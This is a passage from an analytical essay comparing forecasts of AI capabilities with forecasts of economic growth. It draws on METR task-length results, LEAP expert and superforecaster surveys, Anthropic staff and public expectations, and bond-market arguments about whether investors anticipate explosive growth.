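Forecasters have had more practice with AI since 2022, but progress has continued to surprise them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures software tasks by how long they take skilled people and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, when LEAP, a monthly expert panel, began a new survey. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the length had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert had expected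 by the end of the year.

Superforecasters have also had to predict when AI would forecast better than they do. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform that set by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public 2033 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). By July, the institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In a separate contest, ten professionals led the best team of bots by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the professionals' latest lead at 0.26 points, a gap that chance could easily explain.

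Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison. It argues that the 2024 baseline is out of date and that many of the questions, such as those on weather or share prices, favour whoever can process the most data. In *Not So Fast*, the company adds that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. One superforecaster on the panel thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI". This sounds like a belief in human uniqueness applied to one's own trade, but superforecasters gave the earliest date of the three groups, so any such belief didn't make their forecast the most cautious.

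### The economy so far

The economy has been much less surprising. US growth was 2.4% in 2025, and in June 2026 Payne's *Kiplinger GDP Outlook* described a "moderate 2% growth pace" that would continue into 2027. US Federal Reserve officials expect 2.4% growth in 2027, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). Musk thinks AI could raise that to 4%. The International Monetary Fund's figure for world growth is 3.1%, according to Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

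The median economist forecast average growth of 2.5% for 2025 to 2029. If growth in 2026 is near 2%, it will have to average 2.7% from 2027 to 2029 to match that forecast, so economists' forecasts have not been too low so far. Growth would have to average about 4% over those three years to reach the 3.3% they forecast for the rapid scenario.

Productivity hasn't obviously jumped either. Zhao's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻"AI未来"*, a Chinese account of a discussion at Harvard in September 2026, describes the puzzle of fast-improving AI alongside ordinary total factor productivity growth and unemployment of 4.1%. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, attributed this to a "J-curve", in which firms first have to pay to reorganise their data and work, and see the benefits only later. He estimated from records of how people use Anthropic's models that today's AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year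 to labour productivity growth if its use spreads through the economy over the next decade.

McCrory works for a company that sells AI, and his estimate is a projection rather than a measurement. Even so, it makes the FRI economists' forecast for the rapid scenario look low. They expect growth in that scenario to be 1.8 points above the usual long-run forecast, while McCrory projects a boost of the same size to output per hour from AI that already exists.

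So far, AI has added to growth mostly because companies are building data centres. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of GDP. The 92% figure overstates AI's contribution because much of the equipment came from abroad, and imports don't count towards GDP. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other spending higher.

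Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest data-centre operators plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026. The increase equals about 1.6% of US GDP, though not all of it will be spent in the United States. The macroeconomists in the survey thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, which they most often put in 2029 or later. Building data centres raises GDP even if they go unused, but explosive growth would require AI to do a large share of the economy's work, and the statistics show little sign of that yet.

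Some forecasts have overestimated AI's effects. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) compares two surveys of businesses. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Even so, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts in the coming year. People who predicted AI's abilities well haven't necessarily predicted its effects well. The essay *What 2026 Looks Like* foresaw chatbots, written-out reasoning and AI assistants. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

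Forecasters have underestimated AI capabilities but been about right on growth. If they expected little growth because they doubted that machines could do certain things, faster AI progress should have brought faster growth than they predicted, and it hasn't yet. The record is consistent with a belief that customers will still want a person. An expectation that normal life will continue also explains it fairly well, since forecasters who assumed little would change would have underestimated capabilities and been about right on growth. But an unbiased economist who thinks technologies take decades to spread would also have predicted this pattern.

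McCluskey's 32% is an average for 2030 to 2050, so ordinary growth in 2026 is little evidence against his forecast. Growth in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of forecasts that expect a boom by 2030. If growth rose in equal steps from 2% in 2026 to 15% in 2030, it would exceed 5% in 2027. Even a boom that started late would have to show up before the end of the decade.

### What forecasters changed their minds about

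In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its panellists to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP asked again nine months later. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

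The institute found that 74% of panellists stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Most panellists may have revised too little, which psychologists call conservatism. Or they may have already expected AI to improve quickly, and so had little to revise when it did.

The average expert now sees a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as agriculture, which fits poorly with forecasts of ordinary growth. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80% of each group in an institute survey thought little would look different by the end of 2030. Someone could hold both views, because the dates are ten years apart and agriculture took thousands of years to transform the economy. The article doesn't name the groups or quote the question, so the 80%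 figure deserves some caution.

In the same LEAP survey, forecasters estimated when a majority of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that can beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance of a majority agreeing before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

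These dates assume that it happens this century. If we allow for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the year by which experts give it a 50% chance is closer to 2057. Anyone who believes that has good reason to expect ordinary growth in the late 2040s, even without assuming that humans are unique or that normal life will continue.

But the dates are hard to reconcile with other answers. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 assuming it arrives this century, or 20% without that assumption. LEAP's economists had already given a 20% chance to the rapid scenario by the end of 2030, nine years sooner. AGI is the stricter standard for office work, because it covers every such occupation and requires AI to beat the best professionals. Still, AI researchers also gave much later dates when asked about "every occupation" than about "every task", and the wording may have had a similar effect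 here.

According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2023 and 2024 people who publish their own AGI timelines mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. A forecaster who always revised too little would tend to keep moving in the same direction, so these reversals look more like people reacting to the latest news.

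### The nearest repeat of the growth questions

LEAP asked about growth again in June and July 2026, this time in advanced economies rather than the United States alone. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expected growth of 5% in 2050 and a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These figures are very close to those from the FRI study, whose AI experts had given 5.3% for the late 2040s and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 9.3%. Faster AI progress should make people think the rapid scenario more likely, but it needn't change what they expect to happen in it, so the similar forecasts aren't a sign of stubbornness.

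The survey's other questions give us a rare look at what the same people expect outside economics:

- US life expectancy rose by 13 years between 1946 and 2023. In the rapid scenario, the median expert expects it to rise by another 16 years by 2100, which is almost the same pace. With slow AI progress, the rise would be only six years.
- Experts expect annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress.
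- For developing economies, they expect growth in 2050 to be close to 6% even with rapid progress. These economies averaged nearly 6% in the 2000s.
- The average score people give their own lives was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Most forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6 in every scenario.

Apart from the fall in deaths, these forecasts of a world with superhuman AI all stay close to something that has already happened. A belief that people are irreplaceable workers can't explain the forecasts of life expectancy or happiness. The looser version of the normal-life prior, in which the future can repeat any part of the past but not go far beyond it, explains most of the list. But there are also separate good reasons for caution in each case, such as the biology of ageing, or how little a financial crisis and a pandemic changed average life satisfaction. I therefore give the list less weight as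 evidence for that prior.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compare what Anthropic staff and American adults expect from AI in *The AI expectations gap*. The data on the public come from Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, but 91% of staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

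Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, reports that the median employee's answers imply growth of 17.1% in 2030 under the model, while the median adult's imply 5.4%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the gap. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of employees and 26% of adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

The model applies the same economics to everyone, so any difference in the results has to come from beliefs about AI. That makes the results weak evidence for Cunningham's view that people disagree about AI and not about economics. The answers about unemployment are better evidence. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong.

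Staff may simply know more. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They found that the same employees produced more after adopting new AI tools. But they also found a bottleneck, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Working closely with AI can therefore give someone reasons to expect less growth as well as more. Experience at a software company may also be a poor guide to hospitals or building sites, where AI saves less time.

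Selection must explain some of the gap, since people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join a company devoted to it. Self-interest may also contribute, because employees gain money and a sense that their work matters if AI turns out to be as important as they think. The surveys can't separate these causes. Agreement about current abilities suggests that the public isn't just uninformed about what AI can do. If employees do know more, the most plausible reason is that they have saved time by using AI themselves. If that experience is the main cause of the gap, the public's expectations should rise as more people use AI agents at work. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, the share of adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, but implied growth had risen only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

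Staff also did not forecast the 17.1% directly. When asked directly, the FRI study's AI experts, half of whom worked at AI companies, gave a median growth forecast of 3.7% for the late 2020s, even in the rapid scenario. The two figures come from different people and cover slightly different years, but the public's implied and direct forecasts differed in the same way.

### Bond prices and bets

Surveys cost nothing to get wrong, whereas investors lose money. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected explosive growth, we would see it in real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. (Halperin is also an author of the FRI study.) People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, rates rise. The standard formula is

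r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, expected growth of 1.5% gives a real rate of 2.5%, about what the US government paid on 30-year inflation-protected bonds in 2025. Expected growth of 18% would give 19%. An expectation of human extinction would raise rates too, since nobody saves for a future they won't see. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term rates that markets expected neither outcome soon.

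This is a good argument against the idea that investors are confident of a boom. It is much weaker against the idea that they think one possible. Suppose investors give a probability p to a boom that lasts for the whole life of a 20-year bond. In the boom they will be so rich that the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them, so the bond loses at most a fraction p of its value today. That raises its annual yield by no more than

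−ln(1 − p) / 20

| Chance of a boom | Largest rise in the 20-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 14% | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 3.5 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |

The limit is the same whether the boom brings growth of 18% or 50%. The FRI economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, which would therefore add less than a percentage point to interest rates. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide that. Low interest rates, like low median forecasts, are consistent with a substantial chance of extraordinary growth.

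In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, when they should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth. In the standard model, the fall means that investors lowered their growth expectations or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. But the study covers only a handful of releases, and investors may have expected even better models than they got.

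The formula also treats everyone as one average saver. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more, which would push rates down just as a boom approached. An investor who is sure the market is wrong can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet may take years to pay off. Investors also read the same economists as everyone else. If they share the expectation that normal life will continue, low interest rates reflect the same forecast and aren't independent evidence for it.

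Company spending doesn't settle the matter either, because the planned $500 billion increase in data-centre investment could pay off even if AI doesn't transform the economy. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, it has to earn about $130 billion a year after running costs, or around 0.4% of US GDP.

EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether US output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against, which corresponds to a 20% chance. That is high for something without precedent in a modern rich economy, although it reflects the views of the people who took the bet rather than of a market. The person betting on the boom probably thinks it is likelier than 20%, because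 the winnings would be worth less when everyone was already getting rich.
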